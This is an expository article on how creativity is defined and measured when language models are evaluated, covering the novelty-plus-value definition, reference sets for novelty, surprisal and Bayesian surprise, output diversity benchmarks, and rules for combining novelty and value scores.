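# Defining and measuring creativity when AI is evaluated on creative writing, problem-solving and research ideas

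## The standard definition of creativity and three ways it is put to raters

Most psychologists define creativity as the production of ideas or things that are both new and of some value. Researchers in artificial intelligence try to measure it in the output of language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of text to continue a passage word by word and can therefore draft a story, suggest what to do with a broken umbrella or propose an experiment. They usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The scores may come from raters, people who read and judge the answers, or from a formula or a second language model used instead because people are slow and expensive. Researchers often check these substitutes by computing the correlation between their scores and the raters' scores, a number between −1 and 1 that is close to 1 when the two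 sets of scores rise and fall together and near 0 when they have little relation to each other.

Raters rarely work from a definition of creativity. They answer a question written for the task, so readers of film plots, judges of household fixes and reviewers of research are each asked something different. The meaning of a creativity score depends on how well the question reflects the definition, so this section starts with the definition.

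### Novelty plus value

Modern creativity research began in 1950, when the American psychologist J. P. Guilford gave his presidential address to the American Psychological Association on creativity. *A History of Creativity for Future AI Research* (Still and d'Inverno, 2016) describes how Guilford, a specialist in mental measurement, presented creativity as a measurable ability distinct from intelligence. He said that "the creative person has novel ideas." Three years later, the psychologist Morris Stein added a second requirement, defining a creative work as a novel work that some group, at some point in time, accepts as "tenable or useful or satisfying".

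Most later definitions restate Stein's. In 2012 Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger traced the formula's history and gave it its usual name, the "standard definition", and its usual wording, "Creativity requires both originality and effectiveness." The 2012 article is still the most-cited paper in the *Creativity Research Journal*, according to *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* (Kim and Runco, 2026). *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act* (Abraham, 2023) lists "novel", "unique", "new" and "unusual" as substitutes for the first half, and "useful", "valuable", "adaptive", "fitting" and "appropriate" for the second. The choice of word often matters little, though "useful" suits a tool better than a poem.

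The classic reason for requiring usefulness as well as originality is Immanuel Kant's 1790 observation that there can be "original nonsense". A random string of letters may never have been typed before, but nobody would call it creative. Abraham cites an early warning from the psychologist Frank Barron that rare answers can also come from ignorance or delusion, and a test of rarity alone would reward such answers. Kim and Runco give the examples of an aeroplane made of cinder blocks, which is highly original but useless, and a reinvented wheel, which is useful but not original.

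The two-part definition is widely accepted but not always used. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, says it is by far the most common definition but complains that creativity researchers have paid too little attention to what they mean by the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) quotes the psychologist James Kaufman as saying that experimenters often do not define creativity at all.

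Nobody seriously disputes that creativity requires novelty. The objections are to the value requirement, and two of them matter to anyone who writes questions for raters. The first is that value explains nothing about creativity. The philosopher Dustin Stokes compares it to telling someone that a carburettor is useful, which gives them no idea how it works. Defenders reply that a requirement need not be informative. Bachelors have to be men, for example, and that isn't informative either. They also argue that "creative" is a term of praise, like "progress", which nobody applies to a change for the worse.

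The other objection to requiring value uses wicked examples, such as creative accounting or a creative murder. If an ingenious instrument of torture is creative but has no value, then creativity does not require value. Berys Gaut answers that the instrument need only be good of its kind, that is, good as a method of torture. Paisley Livingston answers that it need only be an effective means to its intended end. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird reject both answers. They imagine an elaborate torture device that fails even as a torture device because it kills its victims at once. They hold that it may still be creative if it is new and its maker produced it in the right way.

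Gaut and Livingston's view is more usable for evaluation, because a rater can judge whether a plan would work, or whether a plot hangs together, without approving of either. On Hills and Bird's view, creativity depends entirely on how the thing was made, which a rater can't see from a finished text. Robert Weisberg, a psychologist who would also drop value from the definition, has a more practical worry, which Abraham reports. Judgements of value shift over the decades, so any classification of works as creative will shift with them. A benchmark can limit this problem by recording who judged and when, which is more or less what Stein's "group" and "point in time" already require.

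Abraham proposes returning to the last of Stein's three adjectives and defining a creative idea as one that is novel and satisfying. The advantage of "satisfying" is that it applies equally to a working machine and a good poem, and that creators can judge by it as well as audiences. It may be too broad for scoring, however, because a rater given only that word could reasonably reward a comfortable, familiar ending.

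### Boden's three criteria

The philosopher Margaret Boden, who wrote about computers and creativity for decades, added surprise as a third condition. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden (2004) defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas and objects that are "new, surprising, and valuable". Researchers who study creative computer programs have adopted this definition more than most. It raises the questions of whom an idea must be new to and how it must be surprising, which the standard definition doesn't address.

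On the first question, Boden separates two kinds of novelty. An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, when it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative, or H-creative, when as far as anyone knows no one has had it before. Suppose a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* remarks that sleep is like someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the image first, but it would be odd to deny that the remark was creative unless someone had steered the child towards it. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative, since it must be new to its author. Newton's calculus was P-creative whether or not Leibniz had it first. Historians of science and art care mostly about H-creativity, while Boden, who wanted to know how minds produce new ideas, cared about P-creativity.

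Boden links three kinds of surprise to three ways of producing ideas. Combining familiar ideas, such as describing an atom as a small solar system, can surprise us because the result is improbable, like a 100-to-1 outsider winning the Derby. Exploring an existing style can surprise us by revealing a possibility nobody had noticed in it. Dickens did this when he piled up adjectives to describe Scrooge, which English grammar already allowed. Changing the rules of a style can produce an idea that seems to have been impossible until someone had it. Schoenberg did this when he dropped the rule that a piece must begin and end in its home key, making music that had been impossible under the old rules.

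Boden says nobody could make a similar count for "valuable", because aesthetic values are hard to put into words, vary between cultures and change over time. She also insists that creativity comes in degrees, so we should ask of an idea "Just how creative is it, and in just which way(s)?" rather than whether it is creative. Most evaluation sets do not follow this advice, understandably, because a measure is easier to test against two clearly separated groups.

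Simonton also prefers three criteria to two, and adapts his (originality, usefulness and surprise) from the test that the US Patent Office applies to inventions. At least two introductory psychology texts, Noba and UCF Pressbooks' *Thinking and Intelligence*, now recommend his version to students as probably the best definition available. Evaluators can therefore choose a respectable definition with either two criteria or three, and their choice affects whether they ask raters about predictability.

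### Divergent and convergent thinking

Divergent and convergent thinking are separate concepts from the standard definition, but they are often discussed alongside it and easily confused with it. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) defines divergent thinking as the capacity "to generate multiple distinct solutions to an open-ended problem". Convergent thinking is narrowing many possibilities down to the one answer that meets the requirements. Psychologists test divergent thinking with the Alternative Uses Task, which goes back to Guilford and in which a person lists as many uses as possible for an ordinary object such as a brick. They test convergent thinking with Sarnoff Mednick's Remote Associates Test, in which a person sees three words and has to find a fourth that links them all.

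Most creative work involves both generating and evaluating ideas. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes people first generating ideas and then examining them for novelty and effectiveness. It also notes that some problems have a correct solution that people reach only by thinking in a new way, usually after getting stuck on an obvious approach that doesn't work. The scoring guide in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* likewise grades generating ideas separately from evaluating them. The criteria for generating ideas are the number of distinct ideas, how varied and novel they are, and whether they are feasible and address the problem.

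Divergent thinking is a poor match for novelty, and convergent thinking for value, because the two kinds of thinking are activities while novelty and value are properties of results. Someone can list thirty commonplace uses for a brick, or converge on a single answer that nobody had thought of. A high count on the Alternative Uses Task is evidence of a skill that often helps people produce novel and valuable things, but it does not show that any particular answer on the list is novel and valuable.

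The distinction matters more with language models, because classical tests give credit for fluency, the number of answers, and a model can easily produce hundreds. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason not to simply reuse the old tests on language models. They add that the tests take a lot of human labour to score and that the scorers bring their own biases.

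### From the property to the procedure

Psychologists call what a test is meant to measure a construct, and the procedure that produces a score an operationalisation. Creativity is a construct, and asking raters to score a story from 1 to 5 for originality is one way to operationalise it. Counting how many of the story's phrases already appear on the web is another. Either method might work, and either might fail in ways that can't be predicted from the definition of creativity.

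*CreBench* (2025), a framework for grading creative work that includes students' drawings, formally separates its criteria, which list what graders assess, from its rubrics, which turn each criterion into a five-point scale. The criteria already include choices that the standard definition does not make. They define creativity as the processes of generating, evaluating and improving problem-solving ideas and of manipulating graphic elements to produce "novel and appropriate solutions", and they cover the stages of a student's work from preparation to elaboration as well as the finished drawing. A grader who judged only whether the drawing was novel and appropriate could rank the same students differently.

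Definitions of creativity can also blur what is being called creative, since the word applies to a person, a process or a product. In 1961, Mel Rhodes added the environment, which he called "press" so that all four terms would begin with P. Still and d'Inverno find this odd because creativity is then both the result of the four P's and the name for three of them. The standard definition is about products, and Stein already warned against judging the person by the product. He wrote that a child who repairs a tricycle bell for the first time may go through stages much like those of a genius at work, although the repair only restores what was there before.

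Abraham thinks the field has ignored that warning. In a typical laboratory study, outside judges score a participant's answers, and the researchers draw conclusions about the participant's mental life without asking whether the ideas felt novel or satisfying to the participant. Green and colleagues, in *The Process Definition of Creativity*, go further and define creativity without reference to products, as "internal attention constrained by a generative goal". On their definition, the process counts as creativity whether or not the person reaches the goal.

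Whether an AI system counts as creative depends on whether the definition concerns products or processes. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* separates a functionalist perspective, which looks at the observable features of outputs, from an ontological one, which looks at underlying processes and at the social and personal side of creating. It credits agents built on language models with the first kind of creativity, though not at its most sophisticated, and finds key parts of the second missing. Kim and Runco offer an optional extra criterion, intentionality or authenticity, on which any purely AI-generated product scores zero. Because of how they combine criteria, the whole creativity score is then zero too, so this version can't be used to compare two models. The evaluations that follow judge products, so a high score describes a plot or a plan and leaves open whether the process behind it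 was creative.

### Three sets of creative and uncreative examples

Lu and colleagues (EACL 2026) tested four automatic measures of creativity: the share of a text's phrases that do not appear in a large sample of web text, how improbable its words are according to a language model, how much it relies on common sentence patterns, and an AI judge's assessment. For each of three tasks, they built a collection of examples, half labeled creative and half uncreative. None of the four measures reliably separated the halves in all three collections. The paper is a good running example because the researchers had to turn one definition into three different sets of labels and three different questions.

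For creative writing, Lu and colleagues used film plots, with 150 by language models as the uncreative half and 150 by people as the creative half. Most of the material comes from a 2024 study by Yufei Tian, who is also one of the six, and other colleagues. That study found that the models' stories had less diverse story arcs and worse pacing, reaching their late turning points much earlier than human stories do. Lu and colleagues added human-written synopses from two film-summary websites and left out well-known films, whose synopses might already be in language models' training data.

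In both sample plots, a clumsy, unlucky orphan has to leave her care home, where a younger friend is hoping to be adopted. In the human version, she finds a lucky penny, flushes it down a toilet, and follows a talking cat into a Land of Luck, where a dragon manages the good luck. It ends with her arguing that people need bad luck too. In the AI version, a fortune teller sets her a series of tasks, including wrestling a pig and singing opera in a chicken suit, then turns out to be a wealthy recluse and adopts both girls. The pig wrestling is unexpected, but the ending is easy to predict.

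These labels record who wrote each plot, and nobody judged the 300 plots individually before assigning them. To check the labels, Lu and colleagues drew 100 pairs, each with one human and one AI plot. At least two of 18 trained annotators chose the more creative plot in each pair, with disagreements settled by majority vote. The human plot won in 88 pairs and the AI plot in 12. Lu and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 6.8% to 17.2% for the AI share; the textbook approximation gives a slightly wider one, about 6% to 18%. A measure that agreed perfectly with these annotators would therefore contradict the label in about one pair in eight. The plots also come from a 2024 dataset, so they are no guide to what the strongest systems of late 2026 write, and using them to train or test a judge would reward it for treating AI authorship as a sign of dullness.

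The problem-solving set starts from MacGyver, a collection of practical problems, also from Tian and colleagues, that tests whether a solver can overcome functional fixedness, the habit of seeing an object only in its usual role. Lu and colleagues selected 573 unconventional solutions and extracted the tools mentioned in each problem. They then prompted language models to write matching problems with conventional solutions, had people verify that these were valid, and rephrased both halves so that style would not reveal which solutions were unconventional.

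In one of the creative examples, a dog needs a pill and is allergic to peanut butter, so the solver presses the pill into a piece of bread, shakes it in a lidded plastic cup and serves it. In an uncreative example, someone caught in the rain puts important papers in a plastic bag and folds the top over. This solution works well but counts as uncreative because plastic bags are meant to keep things dry. The line between the two categories is not sharp, since most dog owners would try hiding a pill in food anyway and only the cup is unusual. The creative and uncreative examples also involve different problems, so a rater who compares one of each is comparing problems as well as solutions, and a strange problem may make its solution seem stranger.

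For research ideas Lu and colleagues turned to peer review. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews, including numerical scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, for accepted and rejected submissions alike. In 2024 it received 7,262 submissions and accepted 2,185. The selection went in steps:

1. They took papers from the top and bottom of the range of average review scores, which left 1,093 accepted and 1,093 rejected papers.
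2. They sorted these by average soundness and average presentation, in four bands each, which makes 16 possible combinations.
3. Within each combination they sampled equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, and ended up with 513 of each.
4. They kept only the introduction of each paper, where authors set out their idea.

Lu and colleagues used accepted papers as the creative half and rejected papers as the uncreative half. They reason that if two papers are about equally sound and well presented, and reviewers accept only one, the difference probably lies in contribution, which they treat as the research equivalent of creativity. They checked this on 74 of the papers and report that accepted papers had higher contribution scores in 14 of 16 groups. Their table of group averages shows only 14 groups, with accepted papers ahead in 12. Some gaps are wide (3.80 against 2.80 in one group,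 on a scale that runs to 4), and others are a few tenths of a point. The matching therefore separates papers by contribution in most groups, but it cannot remove every other influence on acceptance, such as a reviewer's doubts about the experiments that a coarse soundness band misses. The link to novelty can also be loose. In the printed samples, the accepted paper trains a game-playing system on records of past opponents, while the rejected one offers a direct, one-step solution to a clustering problem that people normally solve by repeated approximation. From the introductions alone, the rejected idea is not clearly less original.

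### Three questions for raters

Besides the 100-pair check on film plots, Lu and colleagues ran a smaller check on all three collections. Annotators picked one item from each random pair, following a short instruction written for the task. The key words in these instructions differ more than one might expect from a team using a single definition.

| Task | Creative half | Uncreative half | Key words for raters | Property in question |
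|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film plots | 150 by people | 150 by language models | "How predictable is the plot? How original are the events and developments?" | Surprise and novelty |
| Practical problems | 573 unconventional solutions | Matching conventional solutions | "Select the pair that is more unconventional" | Distance from the usual method |
| Research introductions | 513 accepted papers | 513 rejected papers | "higher contribution, bringing more new scientific breakthroughs and innovation" | Novelty together with importance to a field |

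Only the plot instruction uses the word "creative", which it explains in terms of predictability (Boden's surprise) and originality (novelty). It leaves out value, so a rater who took it literally would have to pick a plot that was unpredictable because it made no sense. The instruction for practical problems is narrower still. "Unconventional" refers only to departing from normal practice, which a solution can do by being worse. A rater who followed the wording should choose an unworkable scheme over the plastic bag.

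Unlike the wording for practical problems, the research instruction requires raters to weigh novelty and importance together and give one answer, because a breakthrough must be both new and important. The ICLR scale behind the labels also combines the two, since reviewers scoring contribution consider whether the questions are important and the results worth sharing as well as whether the ideas are original. A highly original idea about something trivial would do well under the practical-problem wording and badly under the research instruction. Whether the three questions still measure one underlying property is an empirical question that the study design does not resolve.

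The smaller check used 30 random pairs from each collection, 90 in all. Six graduate students with good professional English judged them, with two working independently on each pair. Their choices agreed with the labels 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is enough to show that the labels reflect something people can see, but the agreement is fairly modest. With 90 pairs, sampling error alone leaves a margin of about nine percentage points either way, and the overall figure doesn't show how the tasks compare. If agreement on the film plots was around 88%, as in the larger check, the other two collections would have averaged roughly 65%. This estimate rests on an assumption, but it fits what the samples suggest, that telling a human plot from an AI one is easier than telling an accepted introduction from a rejected one. Since people following the instruction disagreed with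 the labels in about one case out of four, no automatic measure should be expected to match the labels perfectly.

Lu and colleagues start from the standard definition but call value "acceptability", meaning that an idea suits its purpose and constraints. They say they emphasise novelty because the way they built the collections had already filtered out infeasible or low-quality examples. This explains why two of the three instructions leave value out, and it seems reasonable for the practical problems, since people had checked that the conventional solutions were valid. For research papers, matching on soundness and presentation makes the two halves about equally good but does not ensure that either is good, since the bands they describe start at 2.0, which the reviewers' scale labels "fair". They describe no such filter for film plots, and the original evidence against the AI stories included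 poor pacing, which is a defect of craft. The writing labels therefore probably reflect some value as well as novelty, and raters who preferred the human plots may have been responding partly to better storytelling.

Because the filtering removed most of the nonsense, Kant's problem hardly arises in these collections. A measure that rewarded strangeness regardless of sense could do well on them and then fail on unfiltered model output. The raters also had to supply their own standard of comparison, because the plot instruction does not specify who is doing the predicting. Someone who has seen several hundred family films will find the fortune teller's secret much less surprising than someone who has not.

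## Novel or surprising compared with what

The people who compared film plots for Lu and colleagues had to decide for themselves whose expectations a plot should defy. Every novelty score depends on a similar choice, which is easier to overlook in a formula because the comparison is made in the code. The score measures how far an output is from some other body of outputs, its reference. The same output can score as very original against one reference and completely ordinary against another, so a novelty score is meaningless unless its reference is stated.

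### Six references

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, reviewed 82 papers and sorted their ways of testing language models for creativity along nine dimensions. One dimension is the source of the reference, which they treat as a parameter that the evaluator sets. The reference can come from the model's own samples, its training text, one person, a population of people, one other model, a group of other models, or the historical record.

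The choice of comparison can reverse a finding. Wang and colleagues point out that larger models do better in studies that measure novelty against web text, but worse in studies that measure how much a model's answers differ from each other. Both results can be right, because a large model may phrase things in ways that don't appear on the web but phrase them much the same way every time.

The easiest comparison is with the model's own other answers. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an evaluator can give a model the same prompt fifty times and measure how much the answers, or samples, differ. This favours models whose answers vary a lot, even if they vary because the model is erratic. It doesn't measure whether anyone would find the answers new, so a model that gave a different commonplace use for a brick each time would score very well.

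The model's training text, or a public stand-in for it, is a better reference for catching copied phrases. Wang and colleagues use the Pile, an 800-gigabyte text collection from 2020, and measure the share of four-word runs in an answer that never occur in it. They chose the Pile partly because it is older than all the benchmarks they test, so it can't contain the test material. They acknowledge that the measure captures rare wording and not novelty of meaning or concept. A worn-out plot told in fresh words scores well, and so do exam answers. On a set of graduate-level science questions not designed to test creativity, about 84% of the four-word runs in the models' answers were missing from the Pile, even for the least novel fifth of the questions. This is probably because technical sentences seldom recur word for word.

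When one person judges novelty, the reference is what that person already knows. This is Boden's psychological creativity, but measured against the rater's knowledge instead of the author's. The rater may therefore score an idea as novel when it is well known to others. *A Big Data Approach to Computational Creativity* (2013), which describes a system for inventing recipes, accepts that the same dish may be novel to one observer and familiar to another. For a tool that helps one cook, that cook's knowledge may well be the right reference.

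When the comparison is with a population of people, the evaluator counts how many of them gave the same answer, which favours answers that are rare in that group. The result depends on who is in the group, since potters and primary-school children will not list the same uses for a brick. It also depends on the group's size, because many ordinary answers look unique in a small group. A newer problem is that respondents recruited online may paste in a chatbot's answer and so turn a human reference into a model one without anyone noticing.

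Comparison with other models favours output that is unlike theirs. This is useful to a team that wants to brainstorm with several models and get different ideas from each. It misleads when the other models have odd habits, because an answer any ordinary person would give can then look original.

Claims such as "the first proof" or "new to science" have to be checked against everything people have ever made. Boden calls this kind of novelty historical creativity. Wang and colleagues call the setting imaginary, since nobody has such a complete record, and name internet-scale and library-scale databases as approximations. Searching these databases favours real firsts, but it also favours old ideas that were never published or were published in a language the database covers badly.

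### Novelty without surprise, and surprise without novelty

Surprise also needs a reference, but of a different type. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, reviewed mathematical models of both and complained that researchers use the words almost interchangeably. In their account, detecting novelty means checking memory for whether the observer has met something before. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what the observer expected and what happened, so something can be "unanticipated without being un-experienced", they write. Expectations come from experience, but comparing an event with an expectation does not require a search through memory.

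Something can be surprising without being novel, like meeting your dentist halfway up a mountain. You know the face but did not expect it there. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) gives the example of a composer putting a strange chord into a familiar progression. It also describes the opposite case, a highly novel piece with little internal surprise because its structure is consistent. A listener who has never heard anything like it may know after a minute roughly what each bar will bring. The AI-written film plot with the pig wrestling comes close to this second case, since its tasks were probably new but its ending was predictable.

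*Automating Creativity* (2024) distinguishes novelty, which is judged against existing concepts, from surprise, which is judged against the evaluator's expectations. The evaluator can be the machine, the creator or the customer, and their expectations may differ. Someone writing questions for raters can therefore ask either "Have you seen this before?" or "Did you see this coming?", and a rater can answer no to one and yes to the other.

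### Surprisal

Researchers usually measure unexpectedness with surprisal, a quantity from Claude Shannon's information theory. An event with probability p has a surprisal of −log₂ p bits. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. Researchers use the same formula for novelty and surprise, depending on where p comes from. It gives a novelty score if p is the frequency of an answer in a body of earlier outputs, and a surprise score if p is the probability that a person or model assigned in advance.

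Suppose an evaluator asks 100 people for one use of a brick. Twenty say doorstop, five say bookend and one says pigment, with the brick ground up for paint. The evaluator then samples a model 40 times, and it answers pigment 39 times and doorstop once.

| Answer | People, out of 100 | Surprisal against people | Model samples, out of 40 | Surprisal against the model's own samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
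| Doorstop | 20 | 2.3 bits | 1 | 5.3 bits |
| Bookend | 5 | 4.3 bits | 0 | undefined |
| Pigment | 1 | 6.6 bits | 39 | 0.04 bits |

Pigment is the rarest of these answers among people, but the model gives it almost every time. The model would score as highly original on a benchmark that compares one answer per prompt with the human list, though someone who used it every day would soon find it dull.

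The human figures are also less certain than they look. One person in 100 gave pigment, so the 95% interval for its true rate is about 0.03% to 5.4%, which corresponds to a surprisal of 4.2 to 11.9 bits. Bookend's interval is 3.1 to 5.9 bits, so the two overlap, and 100 people are too few to establish that pigment is the rarer idea. An answer nobody gave has a frequency of zero and therefore an infinite surprisal. A crude fix is to add an imaginary 101st respondent who gave it, which caps scores from a 100-person reference at 6.7 bits. The recipe project calls the handling of unseen elements critical, because its aim is to make things that nobody has made.

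Surprisal can also be high for events that surprise nobody, and more data will not fix this. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has about 14 million possible results, so every draw has a surprisal of nearly 24 bits, yet no particular result astonishes anyone. *DeepCreativity* (2022) gives the smaller example of ten equally likely events, all improbable but none surprising, and reports a proposal to take the probability of the most likely event into account. A simple version subtracts the surprisal of the most likely event, which gives zero for every lottery draw. If doorstop is the most common answer in the brick survey, pigment scores 4.3 bits on this measure.

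A language model can supply the probability of each word in a text given the words before it, and perplexity summarises those probabilities over a whole passage. DeepCreativity also describes two measures that focus on the most unexpected elements. One uses the single least expected element, and the other counts the elements below a probability threshold. Both take their expectations from what the paper calls an audience neural network. A network trained on sonnets would assign low probabilities to different lines than one trained on football reports.

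### Bayesian surprise

*Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (Itti and Baldi, 2009) measures surprise by how much an observation changes an observer's beliefs. An observation that does not change those beliefs is unsurprising, however improbable it was. The standard illustration, retold in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing*, is a television showing static. The first screen of static is surprising because the viewer learns from it that something has gone wrong. Every later frame is a new random pattern with very high surprisal, but the viewer already believes the set is broken and learns nothing more.

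The calculation starts with a set of hypotheses M about the world and a prior probability P(M) for each. After seeing data D, the observer uses Bayes' theorem to get the posterior probabilities P(M | D). Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

S = Σ P(M | D) × log₂ [P(M | D) / P(M)]

Itti and Baldi named the unit a "wow". For a single hypothesis, one wow corresponds to a doubling of its probability.

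An evaluator about to sample the brick model might think it equally likely that the model answers as the 100 people did, giving pigment 1% of the time, or that it has a fixation and gives pigment 97.5% of the time. The first pigment answer raises the probability of a fixation from 50% to 99%, a Bayesian surprise of about 0.92 wows. The second raises it from 99% to 99.99%, a surprise of about 0.01 wows. Each answer still scores 6.6 bits against the human list. Bayesian surprise therefore matches a user's experience of the model better than a fixed list does, but calculating it requires an explicit account of what the user believed beforehand, which evaluators rarely have.

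Researchers who score creative artefacts disagree about whether to use Bayesian surprise. The recipe project used it to score novelty, with the distribution of known recipes as the prior. *Towards Defining, Measuring, and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications* (2026) rejects it because one new object hardly changes the beliefs of an observer with a great deal of prior knowledge, which makes the measure insensitive. The paper instead recommends either the probability of the object or the distance between the predicted and observed objects. The objection is sound for absolute scores, which all end up near zero, but weaker for rankings, because small shifts can still be put in order if the calculation is precise enough. In *Computational Models of Surprise in Evaluating Creative Design* (2013), Maher, Brady and Fisher had already included surprise alongside novelty and value as a criterion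 for judging designs, and remarked that few approaches tried to evaluate creativity computationally.

### One answer or many

Scoring answers one at a time cannot reveal the brick model's fixation. Set-level diversity, which is how much a system's repeated answers to one prompt differ from each other, is a separate property with its own measures.

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one answer. The team labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them to apply it. Its accuracy on the other 100 pairs was 79% according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix. The model compares each new answer with a random member of each existing group.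 The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The score, distinctₖ, is the number of groups after k answers.

A second score, utilityₖ, brings in quality. It imagines a user who, after each answer, asks for another with probability p, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.8. An answer that repeats an earlier one is worth nothing, and any other answer earns its quality rating uᵢ, from 1 to 10:

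utilityₖ = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × uᵢ, summed over the answers that start a new group

A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores 2.2 out of 10, since only the first counts.

The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, 1,000 of them from real conversations with ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models of the 2024–25 generation on it, with ten samples per prompt. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76. Smaller models gave more varied answers. Google's Gemma 2 averaged 5.66 distinct answers in its smallest version and 3.03 in its largest. Variety alone did not make a model useful, since Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers, 6.74, but scored 2.81 on utility, below GPT-4o's 3.27.

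Eight members of the team also answered 100 of the prompts, and as a group their answers were more varied than those of most of the models. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while the five printed GPT-4o samples all recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Zhang and colleagues regard the group's variety as a rough lower bound on human diversity, since all eight work or study at one institution. When the researchers kept a model's earlier answers in view and asked it for a different one, all three models they tried roughly matched the eight people. That gives variety to one user who keeps asking, but separate users who each ask once will mostly get the same car.

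Whether it is a fault for a model to always recommend the RAV4 depends on whether it is compared with one person or a population. Zhang and colleagues note that one person asked repeatedly about the best car would also repeat themselves, while a population would name many cars. The model's repetition is still a problem because millions of people may be getting the same recommendation.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for repetition both within and between models. They took 100 open-ended requests from a collection of 26,000, drew 50 answers to each from every model, and reported 25 models in detail. They compared answers using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar content. Similarity is close to 1 for near-identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Within a single model, the average similarity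 exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it averaged 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared it with random pairs of answers to different requests, which score 0.1 to 0.2. In the current version of their paper, they describe this as a guide to the scale and not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison. They took pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same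 sort of prose. This doesn't explain all of it, because the original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time, where the answers from 25 models appeared to form two clusters, one around a river and one around a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 models, some of them from 2026, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6%. In the answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected, the river's share was 90.2%. The answers were therefore one very popular image and many rarer ones, not two clusters, and time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tried. This concentration is striking, but without human answers for comparison it can't show that models are narrower than people, and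 the river is a very old human metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

NoveltyBench is better evidence on whether models vary less than people because it includes a human group. However, that group was only eight colleagues, the study relied on a classifier that makes mistakes, and the models are old. Newer systems still repeat themselves. In the 2026 replication, the average similarity within a model was 0.805, in line with the original.

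Work on making models more varied confirms that single answers and sets need separate scores. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave a model the Alternative Uses Task along with a deliberately varied set of personas, short descriptions of imaginary people. Compared with the plain prompt, the diversity of the set of answers rose by 78.8% and the originality of the answers by 26.1%, so reporting only one figure would have given a rather different impression of how well the method worked. The choice of diversity measure also matters. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their prompts to ask for startling imagery, the embeddings spread out a great deal, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant.

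### Choosing and reporting a reference

1. Write the claim with its comparison included, for example "rarer than the answers of 100 adults to the same question". The people who will use the output usually settle the choice: one user's knowledge for a personal assistant, the field's literature for research ideas.
2. Describe the reference well enough for someone else to rebuild it. That means its size, date, language and source, and for human answers, what was done to keep chatbots out.
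3. Collect the reference answers with the same prompt and length limit as the model's. Otherwise the score partly measures the difference between the prompts.
4. Decide before scoring when two answers count as the same, and what an answer missing from the reference will score.
5. Sample the model many times, and report set-level diversity next to the average score of single answers.
6. Score everything again with a second reference, and report any change in the ranking of the models.

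For the brick, a report that followed these steps might read: "The model's usual answer scores 6.6 bits (95% interval 4.2 to 11.9) when compared with 100 adults' answers to the same question. The model gave that answer in 39 of 40 samples and a different answer in the other."

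## Combining novelty and value in one score

The standard definition of creativity requires both novelty and value, so a novelty score is not enough, even with a well-chosen reference. Most evaluators therefore score value too. They can then average the two scores, multiply them, use value as a gate (novelty counts only if value passes a threshold), or report them separately.

Suppose raters score two ideas from 1 to 10. Idea A gets 2 for novelty and 9 for value, and idea B gets 4 for both.

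| Rule | Idea A | Idea B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.5 | 4 | A |
| Product | 18 | 16 | A |
| Product, same ratings on a 0–9 scale | 8 | 9 | B |
| Gate: value of at least 4, then novelty | 2 | 4 | B |
| Gate: value of at least 5, then novelty | 2 | fails | A |
| Separate scores | 2 and 9 | 4 and 4 | Neither |

Renumbering the scale to run from 0 to 9 subtracts one point from every score. This reverses the order of the products, even though nobody's opinion of either idea has changed.

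### The mean

The main defect of averaging is that a high score for novelty can make up for a low score for value, and vice versa. An aeroplane made of cinder blocks, with 10 for novelty and 1 for value, averages 5.5, the same as idea A.

Adding or subtracting a point on both scales doesn't change the order of the means, but multiplying one scale can. If novelty counted triple, idea A would score 6 for novelty and 9 for value, and idea B would score 12 and 4, so B would have the higher mean, 8 to 7.5. A simple average therefore assumes that a point of novelty is worth as much as a point of value, and evaluators rarely check this.

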